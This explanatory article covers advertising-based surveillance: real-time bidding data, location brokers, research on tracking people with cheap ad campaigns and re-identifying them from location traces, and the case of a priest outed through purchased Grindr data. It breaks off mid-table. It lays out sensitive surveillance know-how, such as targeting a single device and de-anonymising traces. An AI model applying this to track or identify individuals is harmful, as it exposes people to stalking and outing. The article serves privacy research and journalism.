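# Advertising auction data as an intelligence source, and what AI agents change

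## What an ad auction reveals about a person

Advertising intelligence, or ADINT, is surveillance that uses the data or the targeting tools of digital advertising. When someone opens a free app or a news page on a phone or in a browser, software usually sells the ad space immediately in an automatic auction, and the companies that might bid receive a description of the person who will see the ad. Data brokers, which collect or buy personal data and resell it, have stored and sold these descriptions, and their customers have included police forces, immigration agencies and intelligence services. The surveillance industry reportedly coined the term ADINT, according to *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), a study of one commercial tracking product by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto.

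A newer question is how much of this work one person could now hand to AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as web search, code and online accounts. The answer depends largely on what information the auction reveals and to whom.

### The auction, step by step

The ad industry calls the auction real-time bidding (RTB). In the late 2000s, exchanges auctioned single ad views through their own private systems. A common format, OpenRTB, followed. It was piloted in November 2010 and became an industry standard in January 2012, according to *Explaining bidstream* (Rijo, 2026), a guide on the advertising news site PPC Land.

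When a person opens a weather app, the app requests an ad from a company that sells ad space, often an ad exchange. That company writes a bid request, a message describing the ad space, the device and its user, and sends copies to the demand-side platforms (DSPs) whose filters match. A DSP bids on behalf of advertisers and typically has 100 to 150 milliseconds to answer (Rijo, *Explaining bid request*, 2026). In that time, it compares the request with what its clients want and the data it already has about the device, then returns a price or declines. The exchange ranks the offers and notifies the winner, whose ad appears while the app is still loading.

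One company has now bought an ad, but all the others still hold the request, and no later step takes it back. In a 2024 staff post on its technology blog, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described each auction as a broadcast to potentially dozens of bidders, only one of which uses the data to show an ad. Citizen Lab writes of dozens or hundreds of firms, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, writes of thousands. The EFF's figure probably fits the total number of companies that may receive requests better than the number that receive any single request, since exchanges limit what they send.

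The analytics firm DataBeat, whose figures Rijo reports, found that about 0.18% of requests led to an ad in May 2026, or roughly 500 requests for each ad shown. Many of these requests are copies, because the same ad space reaches buyers by several routes. The average publisher (the owner of a site or app) worked with 24.5 selling platforms in March 2025.

### What a bid request contains

The only required parts of an OpenRTB bid request are an identifier for the auction and at least one ad slot, so everything about the person is optional. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) points out that exchanges could auction the same space using only the time of day, the country and the subject of the page. Bid requests include personal details because those details raise the price. FTC staff write that buyers have historically pushed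 publishers to share as much as possible, above all location.

Here are the main fields, with values for an invented request from the weather app. The coordinates are in the Gulf of Guinea, so they don't match anyone's home.

| Field | What it holds | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising ID | The mobile advertising ID (MAID), a resettable identifier that the phone's operating system gives to apps | 3f9a…52c0 |
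| IP address | The network address, which suggests a rough location even without GPS | 203.0.113.24 |
| Location | Latitude and longitude, their source, their accuracy and the age of the reading | 0.01214, 0.05312; GPS; 9 metres; 4 seconds |
| App or site | The app's store ID, or the full address of the web page | A weather app |
| Device | Maker, model, operating system, carrier, language | Android phone, English |
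| Other user IDs | The exchange's and the bidder's own numbers for the same person | ex-88120; dsp-4471 |
| Audience segments | Categories that data companies have assigned to the person | "New parent"; "Considering a loan" |
| Ad slot | Size and minimum price | Small banner; $0.40 per thousand views |

Not every request contains this much detail. According to Google's developer page *Geographical Targeting*, the company sends only a coarse location that enough users share, whereas the exchange BidMachine specifies an advertising ID "in the clear (i.e., not hashed)".

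The segments can reveal more about a person than the location does, but they are less reliable. In *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, Penalties, and Other Relief* (2025), the campaign groups EPIC and ICCL Enforce asked the FTC to investigate Google's auctions. They had found a broker's list of 25,854 segments for use in Google's system, including one for active military personnel and another for "People who are likely Judges". As the word "likely" suggests, a segment records a company's guess, and a bidder cannot tell from the request how good the guess was. Requests may also carry a code for the subject of the page, such as divorce, bankruptcy or mental health, but someone who reads about bankruptcy may be a law student rather than a person in financial trouble.

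### Why an advertising ID is not anonymous

The most useful entry in that table for surveillance is probably the advertising ID, because it stays the same from app to app. A broker can use it to link otherwise unconnected sightings of one phone into a location trace, a series of timed positions for a single device.

The FTC found that MAIDs "offer no anonymity in the marketplace", as quoted by Citizen Lab, because many businesses regularly link them to names, addresses and phone numbers. The advertising industry long called these IDs anonymous because they contain no name. But a shopping app that knows a customer's email address may also read the phone's advertising ID. Any company that obtains just that one pair can put a name to every row that carries the ID, including rows from years before.

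Resetting the ID breaks the series, though not always permanently. A request can contain several other identifiers, and companies work to match them. On the web they do this by cookie syncing, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain. A cookie is a small piece of text that a site's server stores in the browser, and normally only that server can read it. To get around this, one tracker makes the browser contact a second tracker and pass along the first tracker's number for the user. The second tracker reads its own cookie at the same time and can then link both numbers to one person. Companies can link an old ID to a new one in the same way if a third identifier survived the reset.

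Apple has restricted access to its device advertising ID since 2021, but the ID still appears in auctions. In April 2026, Google added a field to its bid requests identifying the type of device ID each one carries.

### How often it happens

The most commonly cited figures come from *The Biggest Data Breach* (2022), a report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human-rights organisation. It estimates that RTB companies broadcast data about the average person in the US 747 times a day and about the average European 376 times. ICCL combined 30 days of industry figures from a confidential source with official population statistics, assuming that 90% of people in each European country are online. It considers the estimates low because they exclude Facebook and Amazon.

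ICCL's US average of 747 broadcasts per person per day also looks low by its own data. Its daily total of 294 billion broadcasts, divided among some 332 million residents, comes to nearly 890 each. Part of the gap arises because 747 is the unweighted mean of 51 figures, for the states and the District of Columbia, so Wyoming counts as much as California. The rest comes from the state figures. ICCL gives 804 for California, but 35 billion broadcasts among 39 million people is close to 900 each. These discrepancies don't change the order of magnitude, but 747 is more precise than the data support.

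A broadcast doesn't necessarily correspond to an ad, or even to a separate moment in someone's day, because many requests are copies. One television device running Roku's software generated 1.7 million requests in a single day, according to an executive at the ad-buying company The Trade Desk whom Rijo cites.

No newer per-person estimate seems to have replaced ICCL's, and in April 2026 Citizen Lab still wrote of "a few hundred times a day" for Europeans. EPIC and ICCL Enforce put Google's broadcasts about people in the US at 31 billion a day and date the data to 2023, but ICCL had published the same number in 2022, so it may not be a new count. Volume does appear to have grown. ICCL's tables imply that PubMatic, one of the larger selling platforms, sent about 64 billion broadcasts a day in the US and Europe in 2022. Rijo reports that it was handling about 2.7 trillion requests a day in 2026.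 That is about forty times as many, though the newer number probably covers the whole world and may count every copy of a request separately.

### Collecting requests and buying ads

There are two ways to get intelligence out of this system. One is to receive and keep bid requests, which the trade then calls bidstream data. An organisation can do this by becoming a bidder or by paying a broker that has access to one. EPIC and ICCL Enforce describe a surveillance firm that operated a DSP to acquire Google's auction data. Its product could reportedly identify who had been in a particular building on a given day, going back several months. The FTC has also accused a broker, Mobilewalla, of keeping data from auctions it lost. Such a collector never needs to show anyone an ad, and it can search its archive for past activity.

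The other way is to buy targeted ads and learn from where and when they appear. An ordinary advertiser does not see the bid requests. It tells a DSP whom it wants to reach, perhaps people in a certain area or users of a certain app, and the DSP bids accordingly. Each time the ad appears, the advertiser learns that a device fitting that description was in use. The advertiser needs an account and a budget but does not have to be a bidder itself, though it learns nothing about the time before the campaign began.

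A recent case suggests that someone has done this on a large scale. Rijo (2026), in *Alleged spy firm won ad auctions for Starlink users in 105 countries*, reports figures from the security company TrendAI on a bidder that took 12.9% of the ads shown to users of the satellite internet service Starlink, against a baseline of 2.6%. TrendAI's *Invasive Ads* describes the bidder as abusing the bidding process to track and profile people in conflict zones and sanctioned states. TrendAI did not name the company behind it, but six sources told Reuters that it was a firm called Discover-Tech. A share of wins five times the baseline is good evidence that the bidder wanted these users in particular, but weaker evidence of what it did with the results. A company that bids directly also receives the requests, so it can combine both methods, and it is hard to tell from outside which one it relies on more.

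### Code inside apps

Auctions supply only part of the location data on the market. Much of the rest comes from software development kits (SDKs), third-party code that developers build into their apps. Developers use SDKs for crash reports, usage statistics or advertising, and some include one because a broker pays them to. An SDK can potentially access whatever the app can. If the user has let a fitness app read the phone's location, an SDK inside it may read the location too, along with nearby Wi-Fi access points, Bluetooth devices and the motion sensors. It sends this data straight to its maker, without an auction. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that phones suit this kind of collection better than the web does because browsers restrict a website's code more than operating systems restrict app developers.

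An auction row, by contrast, is created only when an ad space is for sale, and it contains what the seller chose to include. Auction data can cover more devices, however, because the collector doesn't need to deal with the app's developer. Citizen Lab reports that one broker with auction data claimed to cover more than a billion devices, while an SDK company whose data reached the US military claimed 40 million phones through 400 apps.

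Brokers have good reason to combine SDK data, which can track a modest number of phones closely, with auction data, which picks up many phones occasionally. The advertising ID links records from the two sources. Mobilewalla got an estimated 60% of its data from auctions, according to the FTC findings that EFF cites.

Once a broker has merged its sources, a buyer can rarely tell them apart. A typical row has an ID, a time, a position and perhaps the name of an app, which could appear whether the data came from an auction or an SDK. Data leaked from the broker Gravy Analytics referred to thousands of apps, and several of the developers said they had never heard of the company. Auctions would explain this, but a developer may also not know where the SDKs in its app send their data. The broker may itself have bought the rows from someone who did not say how they were collected. Documents sometimes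 identify the sources. 404 Media's *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples' Movements* rests on an internal US government document about location data that Customs and Border Protection bought. EFF examined the same document and notes that the agency named both SDKs and RTB as sources.

### One day in a broker's table

Suppose the phone in the invented bid request belongs to a woman with an office job. A broker that bought from both kinds of source might hold these rows for one Tuesday, though a buyer might never see the last column.

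| Time | Advertising ID | Position | Accuracy | App | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:48 | 3f9a…52c0 | 0.01214, 0.05312 | 9 m | Weather | Auction |
| 07:55 | 3f9a…52c0 | 0.03120, 0.06105 | 14 m | Puzzle game | Auction |
| 08:40 | 3f9a…52c0 | 0.04877, 0.07240 | 11 m | Fitness | SDK |
| 12:20 | 3f9a…52c0 | 0.05, 0.10 | City | News | Auction |
| 17:35 | 3f9a…52c0 | 0.04310, 0.05966 | 8 m | Fitness | SDK |
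| 22:50 | 3f9a…52c0 | 0.01216, 0.05309 | 12 m | Dating | Auction |

A woman checked the weather in bed and played a game on the bus. Her fitness app recorded her arrival at the office even though she hadn't opened it. At lunch she read the news in an app that didn't have permission to use her location, so a company in the advertising chain estimated her position from her IP address. After work she spent an hour at a medical clinic, and in the evening she looked at a dating app at home.

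No row contains her name, but the first and last positions are within a few metres of each other, and a few more days of data would show that the phone spends its nights there and its working hours at the office. Few people share both addresses, so the pair can be enough to identify her. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* (2026) describes how journalists at the Belgian newspaper *L'Echo* could identify people from a broker's free sample that covered only two weeks of 2025. The shared ID also links facts about the woman that separate companies hold. Anyone who buys the table can learn about both her dating and her clinic visit, although the dating company does not know about the clinic and the maker of the fitness app does not know that she is dating.

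The table also has errors and gaps. She was never at the 12:20 position, which is just a point in the middle of the city, and nothing shows where she was between 8:40 and lunch. Much of the location data on the market is inaccurate, as the industry admits. Citizen Lab argues that this hardly matters for targeted surveillance, because even if 90% of the data were flawed, it would be enough for the target's device ID to be in the set. That is persuasive when the buyer already knows which phone to follow and can check one row against the next, but much less so when the buyer starts from a place and asks which phones were there. Someone searching this table for people in the city centre at lunchtime would find a woman who was at her desk three kilometres away.

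## Controlled studies of ad buying and location traces

Almost anyone can buy ads, though few people can receive bid requests. Three researchers at the University of Washington, Paul Vines, Franziska Roesner and Tadayoshi Kohno, studied how much an ad buyer could learn about chosen people. They considered buyers who were individuals or small groups with modest budgets and without a government's access to networks. They published their results in 2017, and the fullest account is Vines's doctoral thesis, *Surveillance* (Vines, 2017).

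On its project page, *ADINT*, the University of Washington team calls ADINT "our term", modelled on US government abbreviations such as SIGINT for signals intelligence. Citizen Lab may therefore be wrong to attribute the word to the surveillance industry, unless the industry coined it separately.

### What $1,000 bought

The researchers opened an account with one DSP that specialised in mobile ads. It required a $1,000 deposit and a website for the ads to link to. The study's best-known figure is that deposit, not the cost of following someone. Ads aimed at a single phone cost no more than two cents each, so the deposit would have paid for at least 50,000 of them.

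The ads were still images with no code inside, and nobody had to click on them. All the information came from the DSP's ordinary reports to its customer, which list the ads that appeared and the app that showed each one. When a report listed an ad targeted to a particular place, the customer could therefore tell that the phone had been there.

The team used 20 Android phones. Ten belonged to real people recruited by email within the researchers' own organisation. The other ten were factory-reset phones with simulated users, all 27-year-old women with their own Google, Facebook and Twitter accounts. On the real people's phones, the team measured only how reliably its ads appeared and what they cost. Every result about location or app use comes from the simulated users. The team did not collect the whereabouts of all 20, although a news item from the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab, *Security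 Lab researchers uncover how online advertising can be used to track individuals*, gives that impression.

The real phones still matter to the result because other advertisers might bid more to reach a person with years of browsing history, but that didn't happen to any important degree. When someone opened an app, the team's ad appeared first 79% of the time, and it made up 81% of the ads shown while the app stayed open.

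These are the main results from the simulated users:

| What the team tried to learn | Result |
|---|---|
| A commuter's home and office | Both showed up on the first day of every trial |
| The coffee shop and bus stop on the way | These showed up only some of the time, but at least once for each phone in seven days |
| A visit to one of five chosen buildings | An ad appeared within 10 minutes of arrival, sometimes within one |
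| The number of phones in one spot | The count reached all ten within 8 minutes |
| Whether a phone had a certain dating app | The reports named the app as soon as the ads were running |
| How long an app stayed open | Estimates were within 20% for five-minute sessions but poor for 30-second ones |

Locations were accurate to about 8 metres, the finest precision the DSP allowed. After a phone moved, it had to stay in the new place for about four minutes before the ads reflected the move, so the buyer could not follow the trip itself. The DSP then took six or seven minutes to report each ad. According to a University of Washington press release, a buyer could see a visit within 10 minutes of arrival, but that figure covers only the time the ad took to appear. With the reporting delay, the buyer might not have known about the visit for a quarter of an hour.

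To follow a particular person, the buyer had to know the phone's advertising ID beforehand. The buyer had to learn the ID only once unless the owner reset it, and ads aimed at the old ID kept arriving for up to five hours after a reset. The person also had to use apps that carried this DSP's ads and have one open at the right time. Counting the phones in a place did not require an ID.

That last condition is the study's main weakness. The simulated users opened an app at every stage of the commute, and every few minutes in the building tests. A real person who opens such an app twice a day would leave far fewer location points, and the researchers did not measure how many. They also ran most of the location tests with a single texting app, chosen partly because it allowed ads tied to precise places. For ethical reasons they didn't test anything that would have exposed strangers, such as counting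 the users of a dating app in a particular building, though they argue that it would work.

The DSP does not seem to have been unusual. Between November 2016 and May 2017, the team surveyed 20 others, with minimum spends from nothing to $50,000 a month. All 21 could target ads at a known cookie or device ID, and all but one could target them by location in some form. The DSP did not object to what Vines calls "very odd targeting" in the three months the team used it.

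In late 2025 Vines told the Committee to Protect Journalists that the ability to use the system in these ways hadn't fundamentally changed, and that the industry still had "high demand" for precise geographic targeting. This is an informed opinion rather than a new measurement. Apple's 2021 restriction on its advertising ID has presumably made the approach harder on iPhones, which the team did not test.

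### Reaching one person without an advertising ID

Ad buyers may not need a device ID to single someone out. Ad platforms let them target people by combinations of ordinary details such as interests, employer and town, and a long enough combination may describe only one user. In 2010 the researcher Aleksandra Korolova aimed a Facebook campaign at a friend using only the friend's gender, college and workplace, then worked out her age from the delivery reports.

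That was a single case, but González-Cabañas, Cuevas and colleagues (2021), in *Unique on Facebook*, studied how many details it generally takes to single someone out. They used the lists of interests Facebook had assigned to 2,390 volunteers, typically several hundred each. For each volunteer, they looked up how many Facebook users shared one of those interests, then two together, and so on up to 25.

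Facebook reported no audience smaller than 20, so the team could not see directly when an audience shrank to one person. It estimated this by fitting a curve to the sizes it could see:

log(audience) = B − A × log(N + 1)

Here N is the number of interests, and A and B are constants from the fit. The logarithm of one is zero, so the curve reaches an audience of one person at N = 10^(B/A) − 1. The team fitted the curve to the median audience and found that about 12 interests chosen at random would make half of users unique. An 80% chance of being unique took 18 random interests, and a 90% chance took 22. A person's four rarest interests were enough for a 90% chance.

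The researchers then tested the estimate on themselves. In October and November 2020 they ran 21 campaigns aimed at three of the authors, each using 5 to 22 random interests from the targeted author's list. A campaign counted as a success only if Facebook reported that it had reached one person and the targeted author had clicked on the ad and kept a screenshot of it.

Merino, González-Cabañas and colleagues (2023), a partly overlapping team, repeated the exercise on LinkedIn in *Analysis and Implementation of Nanotargeting on LinkedIn Based on Publicly Available Non-PII*. "Non-PII" means details that do not identify anyone by themselves. The team combined a person's location with random skills from their profile and ran 15 campaigns, again aimed at three of the authors.

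| Platform | Details combined | Campaigns | Reached only the chosen author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 5, 7 or 9 interests | 9 | 0 |
| Facebook | 12 interests | 3 | 1 |
| Facebook | 18 interests | 3 | 2 |
| Facebook | 20 or 22 interests | 6 | 6 |
| LinkedIn | Location and 7 skills | 3 | 1 |
| LinkedIn | Location and 10 skills | 3 | 2 |
| LinkedIn | Location and 13, 16 or 19 skills | 9 | 9 |

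Each study targeted only three people, all of them researchers who were waiting for the ad. Three people co-wrote both papers, so some may have been targets in both studies. The results are more convincing than such a small sample would suggest because the teams had predicted them. The Facebook model gave campaigns with 18 or more interests an 80 to 90% chance of success, and eight of nine succeeded. For the nine LinkedIn campaigns with 13 or more skills, the model predicted between seven and eight successes, slightly fewer than occurred.

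The nine successful Facebook campaigns cost €0.12 in total, and three of them were free. Each successful LinkedIn campaign cost between $0.10 and $0.69. Seven of the twelve failed Facebook campaigns still showed the ad to the targeted author, but in audiences of 92 to 1,843 people.

The LinkedIn result is more worrying because anyone with an account can read the skills a buyer has to know about another member. Facebook's interest lists are private, and González-Cabañas and colleagues got these lists only because volunteers had installed a browser extension that collected them. Merino and colleagues estimate that between 258 million and 419 million LinkedIn members had profile details that made them unique.

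Both platforms had minimum audience sizes that should have prevented this. Facebook had responded to Korolova's work by refusing campaigns with audiences below 20, but the 2020 campaigns ran anyway. Facebook closed the researchers' advertising account a few days after the experiment ended, without explaining why. LinkedIn's guidelines required audiences of at least 300, but its systems did not enforce the limit. When Merino and colleagues reported this in April 2023, LinkedIn's bug-reporting programme ruled it out of scope, but LinkedIn had fixed the problem by November. A buyer can still reach a chosen person there, but only as part of an audience of at least 300.

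None of these campaigns tracked anyone's movements. A buyer whose ad reaches only one person learns when that person was on the platform and, as Korolova's experiment showed, can learn new facts about them. But the buyer gets nothing close to the 8-metre location accuracy that Vines obtained with a device ID.

### Why a few places single out a trace

It takes fewer times and places than interests to pick out a person. The standard study, *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013), analyzed the mobile phone records of 1.5 million people and found that the time and place of four of a person's records were enough to single out 95% of people.

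Rough arithmetic shows why so few points are needed. Suppose one person in 500 was in the same district as you during a given hour. Among 1.5 million people, that leaves 3,000 candidates. If your whereabouts on another day are unrelated, only one in 500 of those will match a second point, which leaves six. A third point almost certainly leaves only you. Real movements are not independent, since your neighbours and colleagues share many of your points, so in practice it takes slightly more than three.

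By the same arithmetic, a larger crowd offers little protection. Among 60 million people instead of 1.5 million, 240 others would match the first two points, but probably none would also match a third. Farzanehfar and colleagues (2021) studied this more carefully in *The Risk of Re-identification Remains High Even in Country-Scale Location Datasets* and estimated that four points would still single out up to 93% of people.

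In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2026) recovered the real coordinates and dates in a public dataset of the movements of 100,000 people in Japan over 75 days. The dataset's publishers had replaced the coordinates with positions on a grid and the dates with day numbers. The density of the points matched the population map of Nagoya far better than that of any other large Japanese city. The pattern of working days and public holidays fitted only one period, beginning on 15 September 2019, and activity collapsed on the day Typhoon Hagibis struck.

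They then measured how many of the 100,000 people were unique. One random point from a person's trace singled out about 13% of them, and two points singled out about 97%. The places where people spent their nights and working hours were enough to single out about 68%, without any dates or times. Adding the other place they visited most often raised that to 91%. Each grid square was about 500 metres across, which is coarse by the standards of advertising data.

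Mishra and colleagues describe their alignment with the real map as precise to the metre, but a record in this dataset can only place someone within a square.

These percentages probably overstate what a buyer of advertising data could do with two chance sightings. In such tests, the researchers draw the "known" points from the dataset itself, so every point is sure to match. A broker's table has wrong positions and long gaps, as the office worker's Tuesday did, so a real sighting may match no row. Home and work locations are much more reliable because a phone returns to them day after day, so a buyer can find them even in a patchy trace.

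### From a unique trace to a name

A trace is unique when no other trace in the dataset matches the same points, but that doesn't reveal whose trace it is. Mishra and colleagues deliberately did not try to identify any of the 100,000 people. Identifying someone from a unique trace requires a second source that links a place to a name, such as a directory of home addresses.

Krumm (2007), in *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks*, used GPS recordings from 172 volunteer drivers to try to work out where each one lived and then, from a web search, who they were. He named about 5% of them correctly, or roughly nine people. Almost all of the drivers probably had unique traces, so a unique trace was usually not enough for him to name the driver. An inferred home position can be a house or two off, several people may live at one address, and directories are incomplete or out of date.

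Studies of other kinds of data show a similar gap, though its size varies widely. González-Cabañas and colleagues describe an attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. Eight ratings with rough dates were enough to single out 99% of the 480,000 subscribers, but when the attackers searched the Netflix data for 50 people who had rated films publicly on another site, they found two. In another experiment, researchers matched browsing histories to the correct Twitter accounts for 268 of 374 people (72%). Browsing histories contain many links that people saw on Twitter, so the two sources overlapped heavily.

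A match can also be wrong. Most datasets cover only part of the population, so a trace that is unique in the data may not be unique in the city. Suppose ten people share the same home and work areas, and a broker's data includes one resident in twenty. If one of the ten is in the data, there is a 63% chance that the other nine are not. The trace then looks unique, but a buyer who matches it to one of the ten by name has a one-in-ten chance of being right.

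Krumm's 5% is best read as a lower bound, because his method was crude even in 2007, when he relied on the results of an automated web search. Researchers have since given the step of finding names to AI agents. His figure also applies only to a buyer who starts with the data and wants to know who is in it. A buyer who already knows roughly where a particular person lives and works does not need a directory, so the more relevant figure for that buyer is the 68% of people in the Japanese data whose home and work areas matched no one else's.

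## The Grindr priest case and other people identified from purchased data

*Pillar Investigates* (2021), published by the small Catholic news site The Pillar, is probably the best-known article to name someone based on commercial phone data. It reported that Grindr, a dating app used almost exclusively by gay and bisexual men, was regularly used on a phone that the site's editors had matched to Monsignor Jeffrey Burrill. Burrill had resigned as general secretary of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops that day, 20 July 2021. Police forces had already bought such data, but Bennett Cyphers, an adviser to EFF, told Boorstein and Kelly (2023) of the *Washington Post* that he had not previously heard of a private group using it against a specific person.

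### How The Pillar matched the phone

The editors, JD Flynn and Ed Condon, wrote that they had obtained the records from a data vendor and that a consulting firm they hired had authenticated them. The records covered two periods of 26 weeks, one in 2018 and the other in late 2019 and early 2020. They identified each phone by a number, without names, and listed times, locations and the apps in use.

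One phone appeared regularly at the conference's headquarters and staff residence. It also appeared at meetings Burrill attended, at his family's lake house, near his relatives' homes and at an apartment in his Wisconsin hometown that was listed as his address. The Pillar concluded that the phone was his. The phone had sent data from Grindr almost daily during parts of 2018, 2019 and 2020, and The Pillar also traced it to gay bars and a bathhouse.

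According to Catholic Moral Theology's *Thinking Through the Case of a Priest's De-Anonymized Data, Part 2*, Flynn and Condon confirmed on a podcast roughly how they had identified Burrill. They started with phones that had been in the conference's offices or a similar building and followed them to places that revealed their owners. Starting from a place is usually the weaker approach, but Burrill's phone was repeatedly at his workplace, and it is hard to imagine anyone else dividing their time between the same staff residence and lake house.

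In July 2024 Burrill sued Grindr for releasing his data, as Melnick (2024) reported in *A priest sues Grindr after he was outed, his lawsuit says*. In *Complaint for Damages*, he confirms that he subscribed to the app in about 2017 but calls other claims in The Pillar's article false and lurid. The Pillar therefore almost certainly matched the phone to the right man. Such records can show when and where someone had a dating app active, as Boorstein and Kelly point out, but they can't prove that he talked to or met anyone. The Pillar nevertheless wrote of "serial sexual misconduct".

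Burrill lost his post before anyone independent had examined the data. The Pillar had approached the conference the week before and offered an off-the-record meeting. The conference accepted, cancelled, asked for written questions and then requested a meeting to learn more about the allegations. Burrill resigned before that meeting without answering The Pillar's questions, and Archbishop José Gomez told the bishops he had done so to avoid becoming a distraction. Almost a year later, Burrill's own bishop put him in charge of a parish in Wisconsin.

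### The group in Denver

The Pillar would not name its vendor. The day before its article appeared, Catholic News Agency, where The Pillar's editors used to work, reported that someone had offered the agency similar data in 2018. Stack (2021), in *Catholic Officials on Edge After Reports of Priests Using Grindr*, adds that this person had also passed on details about a nationally prominent priest other than Burrill. The agency's executive editor thought the data was accurate but turned it down because the way it had been gathered seemed "sketchy".

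In March 2023 Boorstein and Kelly reported that a Denver nonprofit, Catholic Laity and Clergy for Renewal, had also bought data from dating apps to find priests who used them. The group opened in June 2019 with money from conservative Catholic philanthropists. Its president, Jayd Henricks, said on an audio recording that it had spent at least $4 million. Tax filings show revenue of $1.5 million in 2019 and $1.8 million in 2020, and the group spent most of the money each year on data and computing, salaries and lawyers.

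The data covered 2018 to 2021 and came mostly from Grindr, with some from four other apps. The group compared phone locations with the addresses of church residences, workplaces and seminaries, looking especially for phones that had spent several nights in a rectory. Then it checked where else those phones had been. Much of the matching depended on personal contacts that an outsider with the same data would not have had. Henricks, who had run government relations for the bishops' conference and knew many bishops, took the data to them so that they could compare it with what they knew of their priests' whereabouts.

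The *Post* found that the group had approached more than a dozen bishops, while Henricks wrote of "a handful of rectors and bishops". *Working for Church Renewal* (Henricks, 2023) presents the group's work as a response to the case of Theodore McCarrick, the former cardinal who abused young men for decades while the church held him in high esteem. Henricks said the group had been "meticulous" about complying with the law. That may well be true, since Boorstein and Kelly report that no US privacy law prohibited the sale.

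The evidence connecting the group to Burrill is Henricks's comments in the recording and the accounts of two people who knew the project first-hand and disapproved of it. According to them, some of the men behind the project had also taken part in exposing him. Burrill's complaint also alleges that the group bought his data and forwarded it to The Pillar. This is plausible, but it is one side's allegation, and the *Post* could not establish whether the donors had bought data directly from brokers or from someone else who had. It is also unclear whether the group had any connection with the man who approached the news agency in 2018, before the group existed.

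Apart from Burrill, no priest is known to have resigned or lost a job over the data. One of the *Post*'s two sources said some may have missed promotions or gone into early retirement without learning why.

### Whether the data came from auctions

Grindr's chief executive at the time initially wrote, in *In Response To A Small Blog's Homophobic Witch Hunt* (Bonforte, 2021), that he did not believe Grindr was the source. He listed as suspects the phone and internet networks, location brokers, and Grindr's current or former ad partners, including companies further down the chain. The Pillar's article described a phone that "emitted hookup app signals", which suggested to him that the data came from a network, but a journalist's wording is weak evidence for that.

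Later evidence suggests that the data came from ad partners. According to one of the reports that the Denver group prepared for bishops, the group's data came from brokers who got it from ad exchanges. The reports list the type of device, its ID, its location and its internet provider, all of which a company can take from a bid request or work out from the IP address. Stack reports that Grindr routinely sent users' locations to ad exchanges until 2020, and the Wall Street Journal (2022) found that the movements of millions of Grindr users, collected from a digital advertising network, had been on sale since at least 2017. Grindr's reply to the *Journal*, *The WSJ's Old News*, no longer mentioned phone networks in its opening account and referred to data "allegedly" obtained from former ad partners.

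The dates also fit, because Grindr says it stopped sharing location with ad partners in April 2020, and the second period covered by The Pillar's data ended early that year.

Even so, calling this auction data may be too simple. Gizmodo's summary of the *Journal*'s report traces the data to the ad company MoPub, which Twitter then owned. MoPub allegedly passed locations in bulk to partners including UberMedia, later called Near, which offered them for sale. The Norwegian Consumer Council (2020) had tested the Grindr app and found that it contained MoPub's SDK. The SDK both collected data directly and managed requests from other ad companies, such as AppNexus and OpenX, so the same code could supply data through both channels.

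Nobody has shown that Burrill's own records took this route. The documents that the *Post* reviewed do not identify the brokers or exchanges, and Grindr says it asked The Pillar several times for the data to check its origin but did not get it. Some other app companies also dispute parts of the Denver group's account. Scruff's owner said it had removed outside ad networks from the app in August 2018, and OkCupid's owner said the app had not shared that kind of location data. It is well established that Grindr users' locations were on sale through the ad industry in those years, and likely but unproven that The Pillar's data came that way. In October 2025 a Norwegian appeal court upheld a fine of 65 million kroner against Grindr over its disclosures to advertisers in the same period, according to PPC Land.

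### The argument over publishing his name

Flynn and Condon defended the article by arguing that Burrill's private conduct was relevant to his public duties. Burrill had helped coordinate the bishops' response to the 2018 abuse scandals, and Flynn argued that sexual misconduct by celibate clergy could lead the church to tolerate other sexual sins. Flynn also said that a priest should stay off Grindr for the same reason he should not ride alone in a car with a child.

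That comparison drew much of the criticism. The Pillar acknowledged that it had no evidence of any contact between Burrill and minors, yet Steinfels (2021), in *The Deep Strangeness of the Catholic Church's Latest Scandal*, counted more than 1,100 of the article's 2,900 words on links between hookup apps and the abuse of minors. Steinfels, a former religion writer for the *New York Times*, did not mind Burrill losing his office if he had regularly broken a public vow, but objected to how it came about. Readers could not learn who had supplied the data, who had paid for it or what they wanted, and even the person who offered such data in 2018 had recognised it could be used for blackmail.

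National Review's *On Scandal* offered another defence, arguing that data for sale on a commercial market was public. Flynn and Condon maintained that Burrill had consented to its collection. The public-data argument leaves out the fact that the data for sale did not identify the phone as Burrill's. A buyer could get a phone's identifying number and its positions, but someone had to work out that the phone was his from his address, his meetings and his family's property.

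The consent argument is weak because no user could have read the privacy policies of every company that could receive the data. Catholic Moral Theology notes that AppNexus, one of the companies that received Grindr data, could sell it to over 4,000 others, and that OpenX made data available to 34,000 advertisers. Grindr also showed other users only how far away someone was, so a person could use it without making his movements or his name public.

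Some critics denied that hypocrisy cancels a person's right to privacy. Irina Raicu, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, raised the question in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Who is behind The Pillar, the Newsletter Rocking the Catholic Church?* and defended the priest's right to privacy. By contrast, the New York priest Gerald Murray told the *Post* that celibacy is a public promise and that a scandal involving such a prominent cleric was a matter of public interest.

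The Pillar's editors compared their work with that of the *New York Times*, which had used similar data to identify a man near the US Capitol during the riot of 6 January 2021. But the *Times* had interviewed that man and he had agreed to be named, as the National Catholic Reporter points out. In its next story, about dating apps in church residences in the Archdiocese of Newark, The Pillar did not identify the phones' owners because, as Commonweal quotes it, naming them would have required some "compelling public interest". That is a reasonable test for a newspaper, but the Denver group did not have to meet it because it was sending its findings to bishops privately.

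### Journalists with the same kind of data

Several newsrooms have obtained location data to investigate the trade in it. The *New York Times* did so in 2019, and the German site netzpolitik.org and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk followed in 2024. The German teams received records from a US broker (heise online, *Trade in location data as a security risk*) after an online data marketplace in Berlin put them in touch (Scherschel, *Missing Link*). Most of the later cases come from the Committee to Protect Journalists' account.

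| Who had the data | What they had | Source | Whom they identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 2019 | Over 12 million phones | Location data linked to SDKs | A *Washington Post* journalist, among others |
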